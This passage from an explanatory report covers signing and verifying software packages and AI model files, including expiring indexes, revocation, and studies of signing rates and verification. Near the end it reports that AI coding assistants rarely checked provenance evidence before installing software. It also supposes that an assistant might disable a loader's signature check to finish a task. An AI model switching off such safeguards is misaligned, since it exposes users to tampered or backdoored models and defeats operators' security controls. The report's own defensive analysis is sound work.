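A Windows publisher gets a certificate from an authority that Microsoft accepts, and embeds the signature in the program file. Attackers have hidden data in the space reserved for the signature, which the signature cannot cover. Microsoft released a stricter check in 2013 but left it optional. A detached signature avoids the problem because it needs no space in the program file. Windows warns about many unsigned or unfamiliar downloads, but the user can usually run them anyway. However, it normally refuses to load unsigned drivers that run inside the operating system's kernel.

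Apple issues developers' certificates itself. A Mac app is a folder, and its signature covers a list of digests of the files inside, much like an OMS manifest. The signature also includes a digest for each page of the program's code, so the system can check pages as it reads them from disk, as dm-verity does. Developers who distribute apps outside Apple's store also submit them for an automated malware scan called notarization. By default, macOS blocks a downloaded app unless it is signed and notarized, although the user can override the block.

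A model loader could include root certificates in the same way, but a valid certificate would establish only that an identified company signed the file, not whether that company should be publishing a model under that name. Apple and Microsoft face the same limitation and partly address it by scanning software for malware, but no comparable scan works reliably on model weights.

### Registries where anyone can publish

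Model hubs resemble public software registries more than they resemble Debian, because thousands of unrelated people upload to them. Maven Central, the main registry for Java libraries, is an old example. According to *GPG*, a guide from Sonatype, which runs the registry, publishers must sign their files with PGP, put each signature in a separate file, and upload the public key to a key server.

Apache, which develops the Maven build tool, tells users to verify these signatures using keys from a public key server, but Maven does not do this by default. Some key servers accept a key under any name, so users still have to find out which key belongs to the project.

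Gradle, another build tool, can do the check automatically. According to its documentation, verification begins once a project contains a file of accepted checksums and keys. The project can require signatures and limit each key to particular libraries. Gradle can also generate the file from whatever is in the registry at the time, but if a library is already malicious, Gradle adds its checksum or key too. A loader that records a model's digest at first use has the same weakness.

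Gradle does not check files that the build itself produces, since their checksums change constantly. A model loader cannot exempt a user's own fine-tunes this way, because a separate program makes them.

In January 2025, Maven Central also began validating Sigstore signatures. These are optional, but PGP signatures are still required, according to Sonatype's *Sigstore Signature Validation Is Now Available Via The Central Publisher Portal* (2025). At first, an invalid Sigstore signature only triggered a warning, but Sonatype planned to reject such uploads later.

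According to Sigstore's *Specifications*, Cosign signs a container image by signing a short record that contains the image's name and the digest of its manifest. The record can also include the time of signing but has no expiry date. Kubernetes does not verify these signatures unless an administrator adds a rule that lists the accepted signers.

Signing the name along with the digest prevents a mistake that OMS allows. In an OMS statement, the name is only a label. If a user requests IBM's larger Granite model and a mirror sends the smaller one, verification succeeds because the files match their manifest and the signer is IBM. If the name were signed, the verifier could compare it with the name the user requested.

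### PyPI's change from PGP to attestations

PyPI is the registry for Python packages, including most machine-learning libraries. It accepted PGP signatures until May 2023, when Stufft (2023) announced their removal in *Removing PGP from PyPI*. Even on generous assumptions, only 0.3% of recently uploaded files had a signature that anyone could meaningfully verify. One commenter in the forum discussion *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI* argues that PyPI was partly responsible for the low use, because its administrators had hinted for years that they might drop the feature.

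PyPI (2024) introduced attestations as a replacement that November. An attestation is a signed statement about a package file, made with Sigstore's keyless signing. Usually, an automated job on a service such as GitHub builds the package, signs it under the job's own identity and uploads it. The project's maintainers have already told PyPI which job may publish, so PyPI can verify the attestation on arrival and reject one from any other source. *Attestations* (2024), by Trail of Bits, a security company that helped build the system, lists this check among the advantages over PGP.

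Signing takes little effort. According to Sigstore, projects with the standard GitHub setup produce attestations by default. But *PEP 740*, the Python standard that defines attestations, makes no recommendation on whether installers should check them. Neither pip nor uv, the two best-known Python installers, does so automatically, according to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations*.

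PyPI's *Consuming attestations* describes a separate command that users can run instead. ONNX, which maintains a common format for models, gives its users such a command. The command confirms that the ONNX library came from the project's GitHub repository, but does not check any model that the library later opens.

PyPI's *Security model and considerations* stresses that an attestation shows where a package came from, not whether to trust it. It suggests that users could trust the first identity that publishes a project and investigate if a later release has a different identity or none. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that Python's new format for lock files, which list the exact packages a program uses, records each package's publisher, so a reviewer can notice if the publisher changes or disappears in an update.

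PyPI and OMS use the same signing technology, and both lack a signature check at installation. Unlike OMS, PyPI records which identity may publish each project. A model hub could do the same for OMS signatures by letting each developer register an identity and rejecting uploads that lack its signature. Users would still have to trust the hub, because an attacker who controlled it could change the registered identity.

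### When the installer compares releases

Some installers compare each release with earlier ones instead of relying on built-in keys. pnpm, an installer for JavaScript packages, has an optional policy that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release of the same package. For example, it blocks a version uploaded by hand if an automated job attested an earlier one.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested the policy on the latest versions of 1,000 popular packages and 997 recently updated ones. The policy blocked 1.6% of the popular packages and 7.6% of the others. The usual cause was a backport, a fix that maintainers add to an older version, often by hand. One security fix accounted for 14 of the 16 popular packages that were blocked.

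The study also tested the policy on real past attacks in which someone published malicious versions with stolen credentials. The policy flagged 17 malicious releases, but the attackers had enough access to add evidence that would have avoided 15 of these alerts. Refusing every release less than a day old would have worked better, blocking 36 of 41 malicious releases. This works only if somebody finds the problem within a day, which is plausible for malware in a popular package but unlikely for a backdoor in a model's weights.

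Comparing signer identities caused even more alerts. Among packages with at least two keyless signatures, 75.8% triggered an alert, largely because the certificate names the branch or tag of the code as well as the project. A model loader that stores signers' identities should probably ignore the tag, or almost every new version will look like a change of signer. But if it ignores branches too, it will accept a signature from any branch on which the release job can run.

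### Replay of an old release

Suppose a developer signs version 1.0 of a model, discovers a serious flaw in its chat template, and signs a corrected version 1.1. An attacker who controls a mirror can keep offering 1.0 as the latest version. Users who check it will find a valid signature from the right signer and files that all match the manifest, but they can't learn from these checks that a newer version exists.

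Windows has the same problem with drivers. Attackers who already have administrator access sometimes install an old driver that a genuine company signed, then use a known flaw in it to take over the kernel. The signatures on such drivers are still valid, so Microsoft maintains a driver blocklist.

Debian dealt with replay by adding an expiry date, called Valid-Until, to the signed Release file. In Debian's *Bug#499897* (2008), an archive administrator reports setting it seven days ahead. APT refuses an expired file, so an attacker could replay an old index for at most a week. Ubuntu's *Valid-Until configuration for distribution series* includes an example with a 14-day period.

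Debian's *apt.conf* warns that the expiry check depends on the clock of the user's computer. If a Release file has no expiry date, APT by default treats it as valid forever.

Debian's *Bug#863317* (2017) reports a way around the date. Debian publishes security fixes in a separate archive, and an attacker could hide them by serving files from the main archive instead, since those also had a valid Debian signature. A developer replied that users could prevent the swap by tying the security archive to its own key. Since version 1.5, APT prompts for confirmation if the description in a Release file changes, which should expose the swap to anyone who has used the real archive before.

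### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF) is a general design for secure software updates. It combines expiry dates with version numbers and divides the signing work among several keys. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* describes four signed files:

| File | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for all four roles, and how many must sign | Lets the project replace a stolen key |
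| Targets | The digest and size of each file that users can download | Identifies the correct files |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each targets file | Prevents an attacker from combining old and new lists |
| Timestamp | The digest of the current snapshot file | Shows that the snapshot is recent |

After updating the root file, a client program proceeds as follows:

1. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the expiry date and that the version number is no lower than the last one it accepted.
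2. It downloads the snapshot file, compares it with the digest in the timestamp file, and checks that no version number has gone down.
3. It downloads the targets file with the version number listed in the snapshot.
4. It downloads the software and compares its size and digest with those in the targets file.

All four files have expiry dates, and the client also checks those on the root, snapshot and targets files.

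The version numbers stop a rollback attack, in which an attacker offers older files than the client has already accepted. They do not help a new client, which has no earlier version to compare against, or one that has not seen the latest release. The expiry date protects both. Suppose the project signs a timestamp file at noon on Monday, valid for 24 hours, and releases an update at 1 p.m. An attacker who blocks the new files can hide the update only until noon on Tuesday, when the old timestamp expires. The Update Framework's *Security* notes that the client may still be unable to get the update, but it can detect that something is wrong.

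A server has to re-sign the timestamp file often, so the timestamp key is online and easier to steal. The project can keep the other keys offline. A thief with only the timestamp key can hide updates for longer but cannot make clients accept altered software.

TUF also lets the targets role delegate part of its authority by stating that only certain keys may sign files whose paths match a pattern. A model hub could use this to reserve all names that start with "ibm-granite/" for IBM's key. If the hub kept its own targets key offline, an intruder on its web server could not reassign those names. This would solve the main problem with letting the hub decide who may sign each model.

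### What would a signed index of models need?

OMS has no equivalent of these protections. The signed statement has no expiry date, and the verification program does not check for a newer release. A keyless signature has a log entry with the time of signing, but an old date is not suspicious in itself. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own trusted keys, which keeps the verifier's keys up to date but does not affect which version of a model the verifier accepts.

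No major model hub appears to publish a signed, expiring index of its models. Hugging Face keeps a history of each repository and lets users request an exact revision, which protects them if they already know the right one. Anyone who requests the latest version has to trust whatever the hub returns.

An index would be small, whatever the size of the weights. If each entry took 200 bytes for a name, a version and a root digest, a developer with 100 releases would need about 20 KB, which a loader could easily download every day.

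Model users often have good reason to keep an old version, since a new one may respond differently to the same prompts. TUF rejects old copies of the index, but a current index can list every old model the developer still supports. To withdraw a model, the developer would remove it from the index and publish the new version of the index.

Offline use is harder to support. If a loader refused to run a model whenever the index had expired, a cluster without an internet connection would stop working after a day. A more practical rule would require a current index when downloading a model and only warn about an expired one when loading it, though the loader might then run a withdrawn model for some time.

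### How can a developer withdraw a bad signature?

In OMS, a developer has no direct way to cancel one signature. The options depend on how the developer signed the model.

A developer who signs with a bare key can ask users to stop trusting it. This also invalidates every good model signed with that key, so the developer has to sign those models again with a new key and get the new key to all users.

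A conventional certificate authority can revoke a certificate it issued. Revocation affects everything signed with that certificate and helps only if the verification program checks for it.

Keyless signing leaves no long-lived certificate to revoke, and the signature stays valid after its certificate expires. A user can stop accepting the signer's identity, but if that identity is the company's official release job, every other model that job signed will fail the check too.

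The remaining option is a list of rejected digests, similar to Microsoft's driver blocklist. The developer or hub would sign the list, and loaders would refuse to load any model on it. The list would need an expiry date, or an attacker could replay an old copy that lacks the latest entry. It would also need the digests of known quantized copies.

Developers currently rely mostly on deleting the files and publishing a warning. A hub can disable a harmful repository, as Hugging Face did with the fake Privacy Filter, but copies on users' disks still pass the same checks.

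### What provenance adds to a signature

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software while developers write, build and distribute it. One of its main tools is provenance, a signed record of how a file was produced. An ordinary PyPI attestation identifies the job that published a package. According to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, SLSA provenance also connects the package to its source code and build system.

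Provenance helps when an attacker has valid credentials. SLSA cites the attack on Codecov, in which someone used leaked credentials to upload an altered program to the place where users downloaded it. Provenance would have shown that the program did not come from the expected build. To check this, the user's software needs a record of the expected build, just as it needs a record of the expected signer to check a signature.

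The specification has three levels for the build process, and the record is harder to forge at the higher ones. It states that its framework could have prevented many well-known attacks, including the one on SolarWinds, although its own table states only that stronger requirements for the build platform would have made that attack more difficult.

SLSA does not cover producers who deliberately release malicious software. A package's SLSA level also doesn't cover the packages it depends on. A company could therefore have excellent records of a fine-tuning run that started from a backdoored base model, so a user would need to check the base model's provenance as well.

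One of SLSA's principles is to trust code instead of individuals, because people can read and analyse code. A training record can list the exact dataset and program, but nobody can work out from these what the finished weights will do. If someone later finds poisoned data in that dataset, people can still use the record to identify the model as one trained on it.

### Is a model just another software artifact?

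If a model were like any other piece of software, developers could take over these systems unchanged. In some respects they can.

Size is mainly a problem for repeated checks. APT verifies a package when installing it and does not hash the program again every time it starts. A model installer could do the same with 140 GB of weights, which would take about a minute per download. Only a check at every load needs the faster methods, such as hashing during loading or dm-verity. Size also makes updates less attractive, because users may not want to download a model again for a small correction. A signed manifest reduces the amount they need to download if the weights have not changed.

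The number of files is no obstacle at all. A model may have 40 files, while Debian's index covers tens of thousands of packages.

Conversion by third parties is a greater difficulty, though software has it too. Debian compiles programs from source code, so the original author's signature does not match what users install. Debian solves this by signing the compiled packages itself, and users can increasingly rebuild a package to confirm that it matches its source. Quantized models come from many unrelated publishers, most of whom have nothing like Debian's procedures or reputation. A model hub could fill Debian's role by making and signing the popular quantized copies itself.

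The analogy between software and model releases is weakest when someone has to decide whether to trust a new release. A programmer can compare two versions of a program's source code and read what changed. Closed-source programs are harder to inspect, but a specialist can still reverse-engineer one and find, for example, code that steals passwords. Two versions of a model may differ in every weight, and a reviewer would learn almost nothing from a list of the differences.

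This affects revocation as well as review. Software projects usually withdraw a release because someone has found a particular flaw, which a corrected version removes. With a model, nobody may be able to tell whether further training has removed a backdoor or only made it harder to trigger. Developers could adopt expiring indexes and default checks from software with few changes, but users would learn from them only which models the developer currently endorses.

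## How many models are signed, and who checks the signatures?

In 2023, almost nobody who published models on Hugging Face signed anything. Some large companies have since begun to sign their models with OMS, but verification is still left to users, and the available evidence suggests that few people or programs do it.

### Signing rates in 2023

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, compared Maven Central, PyPI, Hugging Face and Docker Hub, the main registry for container images. They collected releases from 2015 to the end of 2023 and kept only packages with at least five versions, to follow changes over time. Models on Hugging Face have no consistent version numbers, so they counted commits, the saved changes in a model's repository, instead. They checked a random sample of packages on Maven Central because downloading every file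 would have taken too long. The table shows the results for 2023.

| Registry | What publishers sign | Signed | Valid, among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Commits | 0.1% | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits had a signature, and only 296 of those signatures were valid, or roughly one per 6,800 commits. The five-commit rule left 128,338 of almost 560,000 models and probably removed many that were uploaded once and never updated. People who upload such models seem unlikely to sign them, so the rate for the whole site may have been lower.

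A signature on a commit is also weaker than an OMS signature on a model. Schorlemmer and colleagues write that it authenticates only a change to the files, and that signed and unsigned commits can alternate in a repository. Strictly speaking, a git commit contains a digest of the whole folder, so a signature on the latest commit does cover every file. But the next unsigned commit, even one that only corrects the README, leaves the current version unsigned. Someone who signs a small correction has also probably not checked the weights that a colleague uploaded earlier.

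Users could not verify these signatures themselves because Hugging Face stored the signers' public keys but did not publish them. It also declined the researchers' request for access, so they had to count the "verified" marks on its website. The figure of 296 therefore relies on Hugging Face's own checks, and the researchers could not find out why the other signatures failed. Some signers may have made a valid signature but never given Hugging Face the right key.

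### Registry rules and publicity

Maven Central has required PGP signatures since 2005, whereas PyPI made them optional. PyPI's removal of PGP support in May 2023 lowered its signing rate for that year, but even over the full nine years measured, publishers signed only 1.2% of files there, compared with 94.1% on Maven Central. Publishers on both used the same technology, so the difficulty of PGP cannot explain the gap.

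Schorlemmer and colleagues also compared signing rates before and after particular events. In March 2018, PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and its signing rate fell. Docker Hub began to show more information about its images in September 2019, and its rate rose. They found no significant change after the theft of Docker Hub account data in April 2019 or the SolarWinds attack in December 2020. They conclude that registries' rules affect signing much more than publicity about attacks does.

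The comparison between Maven Central and PyPI supports this conclusion better than the before-and-after tests do. The tests also found a small but significant change on Docker Hub after PyPI's 2018 decision, which is very unlikely to have caused it, so some of the other changes may be coincidences too. The tests excluded Hugging Face because it had too few signatures, so the study provides no direct evidence of how model publishers would respond to a rule. The researchers suggest that Hugging Face may differ from the other registries because many of its users are researchers, who have little incentive to follow secure engineering practices.

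On Hugging Face, 0.07% of all commits were signed, but the share was 15.1% among commits to models that already had a signed commit. The researchers take this as evidence that getting started is the main obstacle. However, the figures would look much the same if a few publishers cared about signing and the rest did not.

### Who signs models with OMS?

The 2023 figures predate OMS. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used OMS since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalog. NVIDIA describes itself as the first major model hub to offer such signatures. It signs each model just before publication, so the teams that train the models don't have to remember to. As on Maven Central, the catalog's operator decided that everything published there would be signed.

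NVIDIA's pages for signed models have a "Signed" badge, and its command-line tool lists whether a signed version exists. Users still have to check for themselves whether the copy on their disk matches the signature.

IBM's signing of its Granite models is still experimental. IBM warns that the feature may change in ways that break existing uses, and says it released the feature for security-conscious users and to get feedback.

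Google has prototyped Sigstore signing for Kaggle, its site for sharing datasets and models. OpenSSF presents the prototype as an example for other hosting platforms. If Kaggle itself signed developers' uploads, users could not detect any changes it made before signing. Schorlemmer and colleagues point out the same weakness in registries that sign packages for their publishers.

Hugging Face affects the overall signing rate most because it is the largest hub, with more than 2 million models. Developers can upload an OMS signature there like any other file, but the site does not appear to verify it. It is also unclear how many of the other large open-weight developers sign their releases.

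Neither NVIDIA nor IBM says how many models it has signed, so their announcements are poor evidence of how common signing is. Someone could make a rough count by searching Hugging Face for files named model.sig, the usual name for an OMS signature. The count would miss signatures with other names and would include invalid ones unless the researcher verified each. Even 2,000 signed models would be 0.1% of the models on Hugging Face, the same share as signed commits in 2023.

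The share of models that are signed can be misleading because downloads are very uneven. If the developers of the most popular models all signed them, most users could verify what they run, while the overall share stayed close to zero. A share weighted by downloads would be more informative.

### What practitioners check

Verification is harder to measure than signing because users verify files on their own machines and usually leave no public record. For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025) asked 18 experienced security practitioners from 13 organizations about it, in interviews that typically lasted about 50 minutes. The table shows how many reported signing and verification at each stage of their work.

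| Item | Sign it | Verify its signature |
|---|---|---|
| Code from their own developers | 14 | 3 |
| Code from outside contributors | 4 | 0 |
| Output of the build system | 14 | 2 |
| Finished product | 18 | Up to customers |
| Outside software that the product uses | 6, after their own review | 3, but not always |

All 18 practitioners said their teams sign finished products, but only three verified signatures on the outside software used in those products. One said everyone on the team signed their code, but that if somebody stopped, "I don't think much would really happen". Another had tried to interest customers in signatures on container images but knew of none who verified them.

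These practitioners protected themselves in other ways, by reviewing code, scanning it for known vulnerabilities, or keeping approved copies of outside software on their own servers. Several also said that a valid signature from an unknown open-source developer gave them little reason to trust the code. A company that uses open-weight models can keep approved copies too, but it cannot review weights the way it reviews code. Skipping the signature check is therefore riskier with a model than with code, at least when the company already trusts the developer.

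When Kalu and colleagues asked practitioners about obstacles, ten mentioned key management, six mentioned the lack of verification, and four mentioned tools that were hard to use. Several treated signing mainly as a formality to satisfy customers or regulators.

Eighteen interviews cannot establish how common verification is across the industry. But the practitioners were security specialists, and the researchers recruited some of them from the organizing committee of a conference with close ties to signing projects, so teams without such specialists probably verify even less.

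### Are the newer signing tools easier?

Keyless signing removes much of the key handling, the obstacle practitioners mentioned most. In *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*, Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues examined how well this works in Sigstore. Their 17 participants appear to come from the same round of interviews, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

Thirteen of the 17 participants worked at organizations that used Sigstore, and eight participants praised its ease of use. One pointed out that signing and verification take one command each. The main complaints were about the public log, limits on speed and the number of signatures, and poor documentation. Some companies did not want details of their software in a public record. The four whose organizations did not use Sigstore mostly gave organizational reasons, such as a policy against relying on outside software.

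One practitioner's company avoided the log because it could not verify entries offline. Current Sigstore bundles contain the proof needed to do this, so the objection may be out of date. Participants said very little about monitoring the log, so even security specialists may be neglecting this protection against stolen accounts.

A larger study, *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 3,900 public GitHub issues from November 2021 to November 2025. The issues concerned five groups of signing tools, including Sigstore. Two researchers developed categories using 100 issues, and a language model applied them to the rest. On 80 issues held back for testing, the model agreed closely with the researchers on whether an issue involved usability, but less closely on the type of problem.

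The model classified 76% of the issues as usability problems. These occurred most often in command-line tools (19.4%) and in policies and configuration (14.8%). Verification accounted for 6.8% overall, but for 17.5% of the problems with Cosign. In one case, Cosign's verification instructions left out the required options for the expected identity and its login provider. In another tool, verification failed without telling the user which rule the file had broken. Both problems affect the step that establishes who signed a file, and a frustrated user might skip that step.

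Reports about Cosign fell by about 3.75% a month, or 37% a year. The tool may have improved, but users may also have learned to work around its problems or stopped reporting them. People who never try to verify a signature don't report problems.

The study's data cannot establish its title's claim that the newer tools shift usability problems instead of solving them, because it has no comparable count for older tools such as PGP to show whether the total burden has changed. Also, nearly half of the issues came from HashiCorp Vault, a program that companies use to store passwords and keys as well as to sign. The study is more useful as a list of things to fix, though it did not include the OMS library.

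### Do AI coding assistants check signatures?

Programmers increasingly let AI assistants install software for them. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether assistants look for evidence of where that software came from. The study used six research programs, three for supercomputers and three for quantum computing. Shan made nine copies of each:

- one unmodified copy
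- four copies that each had one kind of valid evidence, namely a release signature, a signed build record, a list of components, or a statement of the project's official channels
- two copies with a signature or build record from the wrong signer
- one copy with all four kinds of valid evidence
- one copy with contradictory project information

In each trial, an assistant had to install one copy in a container without network access. Half of the planned trials used a version of the assistant that asked for approval before every command, and a script always granted it. Shan recorded which files the assistants opened and which commands they ran, and did not rely on the assistants' own accounts.

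The assistants opened evidence in only 16 of 2,114 completed trials, and in six of those they had already run the installation command. They never ran a command to verify a signature. In the main study of 1,920 trials, only Claude Sonnet 5 opened evidence before deciding, and it did so in nine trials. Asking for approval made no clear difference.

The overall rate depends heavily on one small model, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B. It accounted for 1,200 of the 1,920 main trials, took about two steps in each and never opened any evidence. Without it, the rate would still be only 1.25% (9 in 720). More capable models did no better in a smaller test on two of the nine copies. Claude Fable 5 opened nothing in 50 trials, GPT-5.6 opened nothing in 72, and Kimi K2.6 opened one file in 72. These results apply to the versions available in early September 2026.

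The set-up gave the assistants little reason to check. Their instructions were to install a local copy, so they might reasonably have assumed that the user already trusted it. They could not download a verification program or search a public log. The list of accepted keys was in the same folder as the software, so even a successful check would have been weak evidence of the software's origin. However, none of this explains why the assistants so rarely opened the files.

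Shan concludes that verification has to be part of the program that runs the assistant. The recommendation is sensible, but the study did not test such a program. Shan also writes that whether assistants opened evidence depended on what this program allowed. This conflicts with the study's results, which show a difference between models and no clear effect of the approval step.

The study covered software packages, so its exact rates do not apply to models. An assistant that downloads a model normally has network access and can install the OMS library. But an OMS signature is also a separate file that the ordinary loading command does not use. Assistants that ignore a signature beside a package will probably also ignore model.sig unless the user tells them to verify it.

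A check inside the loader would run whether a person or an assistant started the loader. An assistant might still turn the check off to finish its task, so a company should prevent the assistant from changing that setting.

### Difficult tools or missing enforcement?

Hard-to-use tools and the lack of automatic checks could both explain why signatures are so little used. The evidence suggests that these two factors matter at different points.

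Signatures fail partly because signing tools are hard to use. On Maven Central, nearly all invalid signatures in 2023 had a problem with the public key, such as a key that had expired or that Schorlemmer and colleagues could not find. They credit Docker Hub's dedicated signing tool for its 100% rate of valid signatures. The tool does prevent publishers from uploading bad signatures, but the rate is also partly a result of how they measured it, because they could detect only whether a signature existed and counted every one as valid.

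Ease of use does not seem to be enough to make publishers sign. Docker Hub had a convenient tool and a signing rate of 1.0%, whereas Maven Central reached 97.1% with PGP, which many users find difficult. In interviews by Kalu and colleagues, one practitioner said their company signed largely because platforms would otherwise block its software.

Requiring signatures does not make anyone verify them. Maven Central requires publishers to sign files but doesn't require users to check the signatures. More than a quarter of the signatures there in 2023 failed the researchers' test. Some of these had been valid when made, because the researchers failed any signature whose key had since expired. But if build tools had refused these files, publishers would have had a strong reason to renew their keys.

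Missing enforcement explains the lack of verification better than missing skills do, because security specialists who sign their own products know how to check other people's signatures, and most still don't. Package managers such as APT check signatures automatically, so users don't have to remember to. It is less certain that this approach would work for models, because a model loader has to handle more unsigned private fine-tunes than any package manager does.

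Easier tools would make enforcement more practical. If verification fails with an unclear message, or if a developer cannot easily sign a corrected configuration file, users will try to turn the check off. Schorlemmer and colleagues predict that a registry with both a signing requirement and a dedicated tool would get many good-quality signatures, but none of the registries they studied had both. A model hub could test this prediction on its most downloaded models first, by requiring a valid OMS signature at upload and providing a simple way to make one. The hub would also need loaders that check signatures by default to find out whether users verify them.
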